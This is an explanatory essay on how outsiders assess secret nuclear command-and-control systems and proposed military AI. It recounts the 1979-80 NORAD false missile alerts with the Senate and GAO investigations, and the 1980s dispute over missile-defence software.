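# Outside assessment of classified military AI and nuclear command-and-control systems

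## What nuclear command and control does, what is secret about it, and who assesses it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, command posts, communication links, software and procedures through which a country's leaders learn of an attack and order, or withhold, the use of nuclear weapons. The American version grew piece by piece. Radars to detect bombers came first, in the 1950s, followed by missile-warning radars, satellites, airborne command posts and several generations of radio links. Separate military services built many of these systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper by the research arm of the US Congress, cites an estimate of 250 individual systems. It also gives the Congressional Budget Office's figure of $154 billion for sustaining and modernising them from 2025 through 2034.

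Other nuclear-armed states have their own networks. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Russia's as similar to the American one in size and age, China's as simpler, with less old hardware to work around, and India's and Pakistan's as kept close to their political centres. Outsiders write mostly about the American system because the US government publishes far more about it than the Russian or Chinese government does about its own.

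Much of the American equipment is due for replacement, and military planners are considering where artificial intelligence belongs in the new systems. The public has an interest in whether that software will be safe but few ways to find out, because the specifications, test results and failure records are mostly secret. An outside assessor is a person or body that judges a system without belonging to the organisation that builds or operates it. Such an assessor may see some of these records, only a summary of them, or nothing.

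### From a launch to an order

US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) sets out the definitions. Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

- Situation monitoring: collecting, assessing and distributing information on forces, possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and world events.
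- Planning: drawing up and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons.
- Decision-making: the assessment, review and consultation that precede a decision to use them.
- Force direction: carrying out decisions to launch, to stop, or to destroy or disable weapons.
- Force management: assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the nuclear forces.

All five must meet two competing demands. A launch order from the president must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without such an order. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls this the "always/never" requirement.

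When a missile leaves a silo on the other side of the world, infrared satellites detect the heat of its engines within minutes. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain track the missile later, as it coasts into their view. An intercontinental missile can reach the United States in less than thirty minutes, so everyone further down the chain has only the rest of that time to act.

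*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Pentagon's public handbook on nuclear matters, describes what happens next. Analysts and computers correlate the sensor reports with one another and with intelligence. Operators check what their displays show by talking to the sensor sites. The commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian organisation, then judges whether an attack on North America is under way. For other regions, the commander of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear operations, validates the warning.

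For their assessment, they look for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar. Officials call this practice dual phenomenology. Solar glare may look like a rocket engine to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo. Accounts differ on how strict the practice is. Saltini and colleagues say two sensor systems must agree before any US alert, whereas the Department of Defense writes only that two sources "help clarify" the situation.

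If one sensor gives a false report in some period with probability *p*, the other does so with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, then both give false reports with probability *pq*. The real figures are secret, but if *p* and *q* were each one in a thousand, the joint probability would be one in a million. If both data streams pass through one computer that makes a false attack appear in both with probability *c*, the joint probability rises to roughly *c* + *pq*. If *c* were one in ten thousand, that would be about a hundred times higher. Better sensors would hardly help, because most of the risk comes from the computer.

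Some false reports are unavoidable. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain a redacted 2011 STRATCOM instruction on missile warning, which its director examines closely in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026). The warning staff have to detect an event against background noise, tell threatening events from harmless ones, and notify the command centres. At each of these tasks they can trade performance against false reports, but the potential for an anomalous report "can never be eliminated". The preferred balance varies: against short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders accept more false reports for the sake of speed, while for strategic warning the instruction leaves "little room for error". A warning system's false-alarm rate is therefore meaningful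 only if the setting is also given.

The president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff receive the assessment in an emergency conference, which can be called for an unexplained anomaly as well as an identified attack, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). Only the president can decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons*, by the Federation of American Scientists, traces this rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper and describes it as largely a matter of policy tradition. A military aide who is always near the president carries the "football", a case with communication equipment and a book of prepared war plans. The president may choose one of these plans or, time permitting, ask STRATCOM for an alternative, and needs nobody's agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Advisers would still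 join a "decision conference" to authenticate the order and make sure the president understands its implications. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote to Congress in 2021 that this role put him in the "chain of communication" but outside the chain of command, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Command centres then send the order as an emergency action message to missile silos, submarines and bombers, whose crews carry it out. If an attack has destroyed the centres on the ground, E-6B aircraft can relay the message and launch the land-based missiles directly. The military uses the term "thin line" for the connections that must keep working whatever happens.

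### Automation and AI

Software already does much of the work along this path. Saltini and colleagues list programs that characterise a possible threat from raw sensor data, track the readiness of nuclear forces, present commanders with options and their consequences, and compose an authenticated launch message after a person has made the decision. Hayes describes a simpler program that handles sensor reports sent simultaneously over a fast, fragile link and a slow, durable one. It deletes the second copy of each report so that nobody counts one event twice.

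According to public descriptions, these programs apply thresholds and formats that engineers fixed in advance. Machine-learning systems, the kind of AI now under discussion, learn their behaviour from data, so an inspector cannot check them by reading a list of rules.

Proposals for such systems cover nearly every part of the chain. In early warning, a model could combine readings from many sensors, pick out unusual patterns over time and separate warheads from decoys. In decision support, which means software that gathers, ranks or summarises information and options for commanders, it could recommend courses of action. Saltini and colleagues add that AI could route messages under attack, continuously revise target lists and help keep old equipment in service. They say they had to infer much of this because so much is classified, and some of the inferences are stronger than others. For instance,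 they name one Navy data link as a likely place for AI based on its specifications and official statements about the command's general plans, although the link's manufacturer does not mention AI.

Strategic Command has been openly enthusiastic about AI. In October 2024 its commander at the time, General Anthony Cotton, told a conference that AI "will enhance our decision-making capabilities" but must never make the decisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024). His 2025 written statement to Congress included a section on AI and NC3 for the first time, and called AI central to the modernisation. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, spoke at the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium of modernising NC3 and of integrating AI and autonomous systems. Salem lists these as separate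 items, so the integration may not be part of NC3 modernisation.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who analyze military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) in June that nuclear AI "is clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon. They said work on it continues, citing cybersecurity for NC3 as an example, but the department is focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This is compatible with what Cotton and Correll said, because they were describing what they want for their own command, not the priorities of the whole department. No official has backed those ambitions with published test results.

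Analysts disagree about whether learning systems have already entered NC3. Saltini and colleagues thought it "highly likely" in July 2025 that integration was under way. Two months later Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state even intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Saltini and colleagues relied partly on agreements that let staff with security clearances test models from OpenAI and Anthropic at or with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Those laboratories design and maintain warheads, so the agreements are weak evidence about AI in warning centres or launch orders. Shanahan's view fits the public evidence better, though a lack of evidence counts for less than usual when the relevant documents are secret.

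Shanahan is more worried about the systems around nuclear command and control. Intelligence systems, conventional sensors and planning tools all supply information that leaders would use in a nuclear decision, and he thinks it all but certain that these systems will use AI. A model's mistake could pass from one system to the next, and leaders might not know that AI had shaped the information they received. Cotton had made a similar point in 2024, when he asked for research on cascading effects and on how AI could indirectly influence nuclear decisions.

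The main official safeguard is human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the United States and China have agreed to keep. Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 also makes it policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. But people may trust a machine's output too readily. According to Shanahan, this tendency, called automation bias, gets worse in a nuclear crisis, when time is short, information is ambiguous and stress is extreme. An officer with a few minutes to review an assessment labelled high-confidence can formally approve it without judging whether it is right. AI could also undermine two-sensor confirmation. If one model interprets both the infrared and the radar data, it becomes the shared component *c* in the arithmetic above, and agreement between the sensors may no longer be independent confirmation.

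An assessor would want to measure how often officers overrule a wrong recommendation and whether the two streams stay separate. Both measurements require records that the government does not release.

### The layers of secrecy

Classification is the most familiar layer of secrecy. US officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to whether its release could cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. To read it, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and an official task that requires the information.

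A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, governs nuclear information. Facts about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons are "Restricted Data" as soon as they exist, without an official having to classify them. "Formerly Restricted Data" mainly concerns the military use of the weapons and is still secret, despite its name. The Department of Defense (2011) has separate rules for accessing and declassifying both.

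Narrower compartments lie inside these. One is specifically for information about flaws in use control, the devices that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. The Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2010) restricts this information to people with a valid need to know. Another compartment covers "Nuclear Command and Control Extremely Sensitive Information", and the U.S. Navy's *Safeguarding Nuclear Command and Control Extremely Sensitive Information* (2023) extends it to material from the former national nuclear war plan. Special access programmes add stricter rules than the classification level alone would require, often limiting access to a list of named people. The government does not acknowledge that some of these programmes exist.

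Controlled unclassified information sits below the classified layers, and the government may give it only to approved recipients. It includes unclassified details of how the military physically protects nuclear material, on which the Department of Defense (2012) has issued an instruction. A researcher may therefore be unable to obtain a document even after learning that it is unclassified. The public also cannot read the basic rulebook, the Department of Defense's instruction *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) System* (2015). Its public web page gives the title and date and directs authorised readers to a classified network.

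The government's main reason for this secrecy is that an enemy can exploit a published weakness. If a hostile state knew the threshold at which a warning sensor reports a launch, it could try to keep a launch below that threshold, or to imitate an attack by exceeding it. If it had a copy of a machine-learning model, its engineers could take their time searching for inputs that fool it. Software companies usually publish a flaw only after they have a fix to distribute. NC3 equipment serves for decades and cannot go offline for an overhaul, so a disclosed flaw might stay open for years. The old systems faced little risk from hackers because they were isolated from the internet, but the Department of Defense expects the risk to grow because their replacements will use internet protocols.

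Deterrence is another reason for secrecy. Cotton said in the same 2024 speech that adversaries must know that the system "cannot be compromised or defeated", and a published record of failures would suggest that it can be. Keeping weapon designs secret, the original purpose of Restricted Data, also keeps other states and terrorists from copying them.

These arguments are strong for sensor settings, model files and unrepaired flaws, but weaker for procedures. The Pentagon has itself published the practice of two-sensor confirmation, and in 2018 it released the 111-page warning instruction with redactions. Hayes argues that nuclear-armed states should share such procedures with one another as a minimum step towards avoiding nuclear war. Even with rules about which categories of information to classify, the same classification marking can cover a flaw that an enemy could use or one that would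 merely embarrass an office or a contractor, and an outsider cannot tell which.

### What an assessment needs, and who gets it

To judge an AI system in NC3 soundly, an assessor would start with the specification, which states what the system must do, under what conditions and with what error rates. The Department of Defense reports that it has turned NC3 requirements into "specific, measurable, and testable criteria". The assessor then needs the training data. Sensors have recorded many test launches but no large nuclear attack, so examples of the event that matters most must come from simulation, and a model may learn patterns that occur only in the simulation. The assessor also needs test results that show missed attacks and false alarms at each setting, along with the conditions of the trial, including any jamming or deception.

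The operating procedures show what officers see on their screens, how long they have to respond and whether they can overrule the machine. Without them, nobody can estimate automation bias. Finally, failure records cover outages, false reports and near misses in service, which often reveal what test designers did not think to try. The five kinds of evidence also depend on one another. For example, a low error rate means little to someone who has not seen the specification or the test conditions.

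Each of them would also help an attacker, so the government gives some people more access to them than others. The general public, including most academics and journalists, works with handbooks, budgets, testimony and redacted documents that officials release. Hearings have an open and a closed part. At a March 2025 hearing, a senator on the Senate Armed Services Committee (2025) listed Russian and Chinese threats to satellites and said these were only the ones she could discuss openly.

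A company under an agreement sees more. It may receive controlled unclassified information to answer a request for ideas, and its employees with clearances may work on classified networks. But it usually sees only its own part of the work, the agreement limits what it can publish, and it often hopes for a contract from the office whose system it is judging.

Cleared panels are groups of experts, often former officials, whom the government allows to read secret files and question operators. In the defence act for 2022, Congress ordered the Pentagon to conduct an independent review of this kind, covering the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning system. A panel can get test results and failure records that no company or academic will see. But the sponsoring department normally sets the terms, and it decides how much of the report the public may read.

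Among outside assessors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the statutory auditor that works for Congress, has the strongest position. It has a legal right to government departments' records, takes its assignments from legislators and statutes, and checks in later years what was done about its recommendations. Its staff still need clearances, and admission to each special access programme they examine. The Pentagon reviews draft reports on classified systems for secrets before they are published, and readers of the public version can tell at most that material was left out.

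## The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

On several days in 1979 and 1980, NORAD's computers falsely reported Soviet missile attacks. News of the alerts leaked to the press. Two senators and GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, investigated with access to officials and classified documents, and published public reports. Outsiders without that access then built on the public record. Borning (1987), a computer scientist, asked in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* how far people should trust such machines. Another outsider, Clifford Johnson, sued the secretary of defense.

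### 9 November 1979

From inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, NORAD sent its computers' analysis of the sensor data to other command posts. These included the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. On 9 November 1979, screens in all three places showed a mass attack.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes the response. NORAD sent up ten fighters. The aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off from Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the secretary of defense. In a later release, the Archive put the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400.

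The warning centre contacted the radar sites, which detected no missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Borning reports that the alert lasted six minutes. NORAD officers later said they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

According to the declassified record, software that simulated a Soviet attack was running as a test on NORAD's computers, and its output somehow reached the live warning display. A review board, organised like an aircraft accident investigation, spent four months trying to find out how. NORAD's commander, Hartinger, told the Air Force chief of staff in a secret letter that the board could not replicate the precise failure, and he left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both (Hartinger, 1980). The record is therefore less definite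 than the newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which many accounts still repeat.

NORAD had seen the danger of testing on the live system. Its officers had asked for a separate test computer, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds. Senator Gary Hart, a member of the Armed Services Committee, learned this at a briefing at NORAD soon after the alert.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by press reports that America's top leaders had not known of the warning at the time. The US replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, disagreed with the reply's tone. He wrote in an internal memo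 that false alerts of this kind were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### 3 and 6 June 1980

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reconstructs the next alerts. At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch, but SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. After the screen cleared, the crews shut down the engines but stayed on board. SAC's display then showed land-based missiles on the way, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

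Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. The numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Most importantly, the sensors showed no attack. The satellites and the newest submarine-missile radar sent their data directly to SAC and the Pentagon as well as to NORAD, so officers there could compare the sensor data with NORAD's warnings. They could not do this with data from the other radars, including those that would track intercontinental missiles, because those radars reported only to NORAD.

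The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Convening it triggered further precautions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours. Borning writes that about a hundred B-52 crews received the order to start engines, and that officers cancelled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the incident lasted about thirty minutes. The two figures may measure different things.

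The fault was in a multiplexer, a machine that put the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. NORAD continuously sent test messages to check that the lines to these posts were open. The test messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing integrated circuit, which cost 46 cents, changed some of the zeros to 2s at random, so that 000 might become 002 or 200. NORAD did not check outgoing messages against the data used to create them, and its staff could not see what the other command posts were receiving.

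Engineers left the equipment as it was, hoping to reproduce the error, and it recurred on 6 June at 3:38 p.m. SAC's crews started their engines again. Technicians had installed a program after the first alert to recognise a repeat, but Brown told Carter that it did not immediately identify the error. Accounts differ on whether this second June alert reached the level of a threat assessment conference. GAO later listed it as one, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from the same day, says that it stayed below that level. The memo is the better evidence, and Hart and Goldwater's list agrees with it.

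Brown's memo also mentions a six-second false warning on 28 May, which he traced to the same multiplexer. The public learned of it only decades later. In July he wrote to Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The chip remains the most likely cause, and contractors who examined it agreed, but the evidence was weaker than the press briefings suggested.

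The date of one famous story from this period is uncertain. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning by a call from his military assistant, William Odom, who reported 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979 in its 2012 collection. But Odom also listened in on the conference of 3 June 1980, which did take place in the middle of the night, so the story may combine two events.

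### The senators' investigation

On 20 June 1980 the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Hart and Barry Goldwater to investigate. Hart received briefings at NORAD and the Pentagon's command centre. Committee staff visited SAC and interviewed officials of the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs and the Air Force. On 9 October the senators submitted classified and unclassified reports, and asked the committee to print the unclassified one because of public interest in the subject.

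The unclassified report gives figures for how often the system prompted questions of any kind. Officers assessed warnings at three levels of conference. The lowest was the missile display conference, held by duty officers at the command posts. The second was the threat assessment conference, and the highest was the missile attack conference, which would include the president.

| | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
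|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Over the eighteen months, this comes to about seven routine conferences a day and two possible threats a week. The routine conferences followed real sensor readings or changes to the sensors, not computer errors. Some of the readings were of natural heat sources that resembled a rocket engine. Hart and Goldwater do not explain why the daily rate of routine conferences nearly tripled in 1980.

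Two of the four threat assessment conferences had causes outside the computers. In October 1979 a falling rocket body appeared on radar as a launch, and in March 1980 one of four missiles in a Soviet exercise seemed at first to be on a threatening course. NORAD's computers caused the other two. Before June 1980 NORAD had kept no records of false data from its computers and communications equipment, so even investigators with clearances could not calculate a failure rate. NORAD spokesmen estimated that the equipment produced false data two or three times a year.

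Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in no way" had the United States been close to unleashing nuclear war. They thought the system as a whole had worked, because people had recognised the machines' errors, and that SAC had been right to start its bombers' engines, since the planes would have only minutes to escape an attack. But they also noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had recognised the error, and asked, without reaching an answer, whether the same staff could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who later studied the incidents, was less reassured. He argued that a simultaneous Soviet missile test or a political crisis could have led officers to go further, and that defence officials preferred to blame a chip or a tape rather than the design of the organisation.

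The senators describe several changes at NORAD. Test messages no longer looked like attack warnings. New programs compared each outgoing message with the data it was based on, and a new display showed NORAD what it was sending to others. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers. Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, a value computed from a message before it is sent and again when it arrives. The check detects digits that changed on the way, but not a number that was already wrong when the first value was computed, so the comparison with the original data was still necessary.

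Senators Hart and Goldwater found the management of the warning system more disturbing than the chip, although they had no evidence that the management had contributed to the June alerts. Four major Air Force commands shared responsibility for building, running and maintaining the system. The senators wanted one commander to manage its resources, but with the people who judge whether an attack is under way kept separate from those who would respond to it. They also asked for an exemption from the government's rules on buying computers, which applied to the warning system in the same way as to a payroll office.

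### The 1981 audit

That last recommendation prompted the next investigation. In December 1980, Representative Jack Brooks, chairman of the House Committee on Government Operations, asked GAO to find out what had gone wrong and whether the purchasing rules were to blame. Brooks had an interest in the answer because the rules came from a law known as the Brooks Act. He wrote that the Senate report had alluded to purchasing as a primary cause of the failures, but Hart and Goldwater had not linked the rules to the alerts. They had complained that the rules delayed new equipment and put low cost ahead of technical capability.

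GAO published *NORAD's Missile Warning System* in May 1981. The auditors were short of time and worked mainly at NORAD's headquarters. They had reviewed the command three times since 1978, once in a secret report, and could reuse the files from those reviews. They also obtained planning documents and written answers from NORAD, and checked their data against the Senate and Air Force investigations. At Brooks's request, they did not seek formal comments from the Pentagon, but they discussed their findings with its officials. They relied on NORAD's own analyses of whether the interim repairs would be adequate.

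GAO blamed the false alerts on faulty procedures and on software that did not check outgoing warnings. By then the Air Force had built a separate $16 million test centre to keep simulated attacks off the live system, having earlier declined to fund such a facility. GAO also examined why the warning computers were so poor. The system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, and at one stage eight contractors were working under four different Air Force contracting offices. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had ordered NORAD to use a standard military computer that was unsuited to real-time work. NORAD had postponed 49 missile-warning requirements because the machines lacked capacity.

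GAO compared the programme with NORAD's timetable for a typical upgrade. Buying the computers took the expected 34 months, but converting the software took 69 months instead of 12. This is good evidence that the purchasing rules did not cause this programme's delay. The comparison does not settle the senators' wider complaint about delay, because even the typical upgrade took 64 months and GAO did not examine whether the regulations as a whole were too slow.

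GAO recommended that the Pentagon exempt NORAD from using the standard computers, give Cheyenne Mountain a reliable power supply and support plans for a replacement system by 1988. It opposed any special purchasing authority until NORAD had decided what it needed. NORAD had already followed earlier advice by putting its computer contracts under one manager, but the larger repairs went slowly. GAO (1985) told Congress that the system still used incompatible computers and lacked its planned uninterruptible power supply. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that after almost eight years, no phase of five modernisation programmes was in operation. In 1991 GAO added that finishing a fully working system would cost at least $360 million more than Congress had been told. GAO could keep auditing the system and publishing its findings, but it could not make the Air Force fix the problems.

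### An assessment from public documents

Alan Borning, of the University of Washington, worked from the public record, and his main source on the June alerts was the unclassified Senate report. He accepted the senators' judgement that the country had been nowhere near war, because officers had time to notice the fault and could check the warning against a second type of sensor. He was more concerned about what the same fault might cause in a crisis.

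A single faulty chip had mobilized bomber crews across the country and caused an aircraft to take off from Hawaii. Soviet forces could have seen some of this and raised their own readiness, which would have given American officers a reason to believe the next false warning. Borning therefore treats the two countries' forces as one coupled system. The Pentagon detected no Soviet reaction in June, but its officials would not rule out that another false alert could start such a chain of reactions. Coincidences could add to the danger. One night in 1956, during the Suez crisis, American commanders received four separate reports of apparently hostile Soviet activity, including one of unidentified jets over Turkey that were actually a flock of swans. All four reports were wrong or had innocent explanations.

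Borning's main argument is that designers test for the situations they foresee, but the worst failures come from situations they do not. Confidence in a complex system therefore requires long use under real conditions. For nuclear command and control, those conditions include high alert on both sides and nuclear war itself, which nobody can stage as a test. In October 1960, for example, NORAD's system reported a massive missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty after a new radar in Greenland detected the rising moon. A mathematical proof that the software met its specification would not have helped, because the specification did not account for the moon.

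Borning could make this argument without classified information. Classified test results might have shown that NORAD's computers were better or worse than he thought, but they could not have included a full trial under the conditions he had in mind. Without such a trial, the argument establishes only doubt. Borning says he is not trying to prove that failures will occur, and he does not estimate their probability.

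He also acknowledged the limits of his evidence. He did not assess in technical detail whether the command network could survive an attack, partly because much of the information was classified. He could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had failed in similar ways, and American officials would not say what they knew. He did not know, however, that Hartinger had left the cause of the November alert open, and he attributed it to a test tape and human error. His account also omits the 28 May warning and the fact that the chip could not be made to fail again. These gaps do not weaken his argument about testing, but they show how an independent assessment can repeat mistakes in the official account.

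### Launch on warning in court

The false alerts mattered most for launch on warning, the option of firing missiles when sensors report an attack and before any warhead has exploded. Richard Garwin, a physicist and defence consultant, had proposed a limited version in which about fifty missiles would be launched on the evidence of infrared satellites alone. He estimated the risk of an accidental launch by multiplying the number of stray signals a year, *n*, by the chance *r* that one would match the secret launch code, which gives a tiny number. Borning replied that the calculation was correct but covered only one kind of accident. If leaders order a launch because of a false warning *f* times a year on average, the total is about *nr* + *f*, and the strength of the code has no effect on *f*. Garwin had allowed for mistaken launches by having the missiles fly unarmed until a further command,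 but Borning objected that Soviet officers would see fifty missiles approaching and might fire back.

Johnson sued the secretary of defense in the federal district court in San Francisco, alleging that the Pentagon was already operating a launch-on-warning capability. According to Borning, Johnson argued that the capability was unconstitutional because it usurped Congress's power to declare war and unlawfully delegated the president's powers to subordinates, since the warning time was too short for the president to decide. The case was still pending when Borning wrote.

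The second argument depended on how many minutes a president would have and what orders officers held if he could not be reached, and outsiders could not establish either. Public testimony differed. In 1983 the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs refused to tell senators whether the country was moving towards a policy of launch on warning. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, testified that the forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning". General Ellis of SAC called it an option the country had and must keep, useful because "the enemy cannot be certain it will not be used". By his reasoning, the government had a military motive for withholding the facts that Johnson needed.

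## The dispute over missile-defence software in the 1980s

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), looked for ways to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. Such a defence would have relied on computers far more than the warning system did. In June 1980 officers had enough time to realise that NORAD's computers were wrong. In a missile defence, people would decide whether to activate the system, but computers would select the targets and fire the weapons once a battle began.

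The SDI Organization, the Pentagon office in charge, convened a panel in 1985 to determine what computing a missile defence would need. One member, the computer scientist David Parnas, resigned on 28 June and argued publicly that nobody could ever trust the software. The remaining members, known as the Eastport Study Group, reported in December that the task was feasible if the system had the right design. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, gave its own judgement in 1988.

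The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) describes the task of missile defence. A missile is hot, fragile and easy to find during the few minutes its engines burn. It then releases about ten warheads, perhaps with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The defence may have a final 40 seconds to hit them as they re-enter the atmosphere. It needed sensors and weapons for all three phases, many of them in orbit, and "battle management" software to track objects, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons and check what they had hit.

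### Parnas's argument

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), Parnas set out his case in eight short essays that he had sent to the SDI Organization with his resignation. He did not object to military work, and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. He said his conclusions came from that experience and more than twenty years of research, not from political judgements.

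He starts from the premise that software differs from most other things engineers build. In a system with continuous behaviour, such as a bridge under load, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so an engineer who has tested a few loads knows roughly what happens between them. In a program, changing one digit can lead to entirely different behaviour, and testers cannot try every case. A program with only 50 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15, and testing a million of them per second would take about 36 years.

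According to Parnas, six features of the proposed defence made this general problem much worse:

- The attacker chooses the targets. Programmers have to make assumptions about how enemy missiles and decoys look and move, and the enemy can change some of these characteristics on the day of battle.
- Nobody can predict which computers, sensors and links will still work under attack. Parnas had seen programs cope with breakdowns only where the failures were rare, independent and familiar from past experience, and where the system had spare capacity and could miss a deadline.
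- No realistic test can take place before the first use. Even small changes to aircraft software require ground and flight tests, and faults still appear in combat.
- Programmers cannot repair the software during the war. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter to make corrections, but a missile war would be over too soon for that.
- The deadlines are absolute, but the workload is unknown. Engineers usually plan such software around the heaviest load it will face, which here depends on the attack.
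- The system would be larger than any before it and would keep changing, because separate teams would go on modifying its many sensors and weapons.

Parnas presented all six as professional knowledge and cited no classified documents, and an outsider can accept them without seeing any. It is publicly known that nobody can stage a nuclear war as a test and that missiles arrive too quickly for repairs. Secret intelligence about Soviet decoys might have narrowed the uncertainty about targets, but the Soviet Union could still have changed the decoys. Secret design files could have revealed more about battle damage, workload and size, since they might have shown how much spare capacity the system had and how far its parts relied on one another.

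Parnas also considered remedies others had proposed. Better engineering methods reduce errors, but people apply them well only after building similar systems, and nobody had built one like this. Mathematicians could prove that a program met its specification, but the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and the specification itself might be wrong. Artificial intelligence in 1985 often meant programs built from experts' rules of thumb. Developers added a rule whenever they found a case the existing rules did not handle, which made the programs hard to predict. He also doubted that any human expert could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight, and if none could, developers would have no rules to copy.

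He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". This is a claim about trust: the software might work, but nobody could know beforehand. Elsewhere he went further and wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted.

### The Eastport reply

The rest of the panel, drawn mainly from universities, industry and the Office of Naval Research, met for 17 days in the summer of 1985. Parnas had complained that none of his fellow panellists had built real battle-management software and that all stood to profit if the programme continued. Their group discussions were entirely unclassified, so they were not relying on secret evidence against him.

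They agreed with much of what he said. They thought that all software of useful complexity contains errors, and that no breakthrough would produce "10 million lines of error-free code". They did not expect artificial intelligence or mathematical proof to be enough, and they accepted that a full-scale test was impossible without a war. They also judged the designs that several contractors had shown them to be infeasible. The contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an accessory that would make up less than 5 per cent of the cost.

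The panel nevertheless concluded that technology available within several years would be adequate, provided that designers shaped the whole system around the software. It mainly proposed reducing coordination. Neighbouring satellites would form a battle group, share detailed data among themselves and send only summaries up a chain of command, rather than rely on a central file that tracked every object. If the weapon platforms chose their own targets, two of them would sometimes fire at the same missile. The panel's preliminary simulations suggested that this would take about 20 per cent more shots than perfect coordination, but engineers could test one group and infer how the whole defence would perform.

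The panel took this reasoning from the offensive missile force. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 per cent of such missiles to hit in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. If each of 100 battle groups works with probability 0.8, and their failures are independent, about 80 will work, with a standard deviation of 4. But the reasoning fails if the groups share a fault, just as two-sensor confirmation fails if the sensors share a faulty computer. If there is a 5 per cent chance that all the groups have a fault that only a real attack would trigger, the whole defence has at least a 5 per cent chance of failing, however many groups it has.

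The Eastport Study Group wanted different companies to build different parts of the defence, and it called for research into how often separate programmers make the same mistakes. But programmers at every company would probably rely on the same intelligence about Soviet decoys, and if that intelligence was wrong, their programs could all fail together. The panel also wanted to keep some coordination between the parts, such as deciding which warheads to attack in mid-flight so that no single area was overwhelmed. It acknowledged that engineers would have to rely on simulations to test this coordination.

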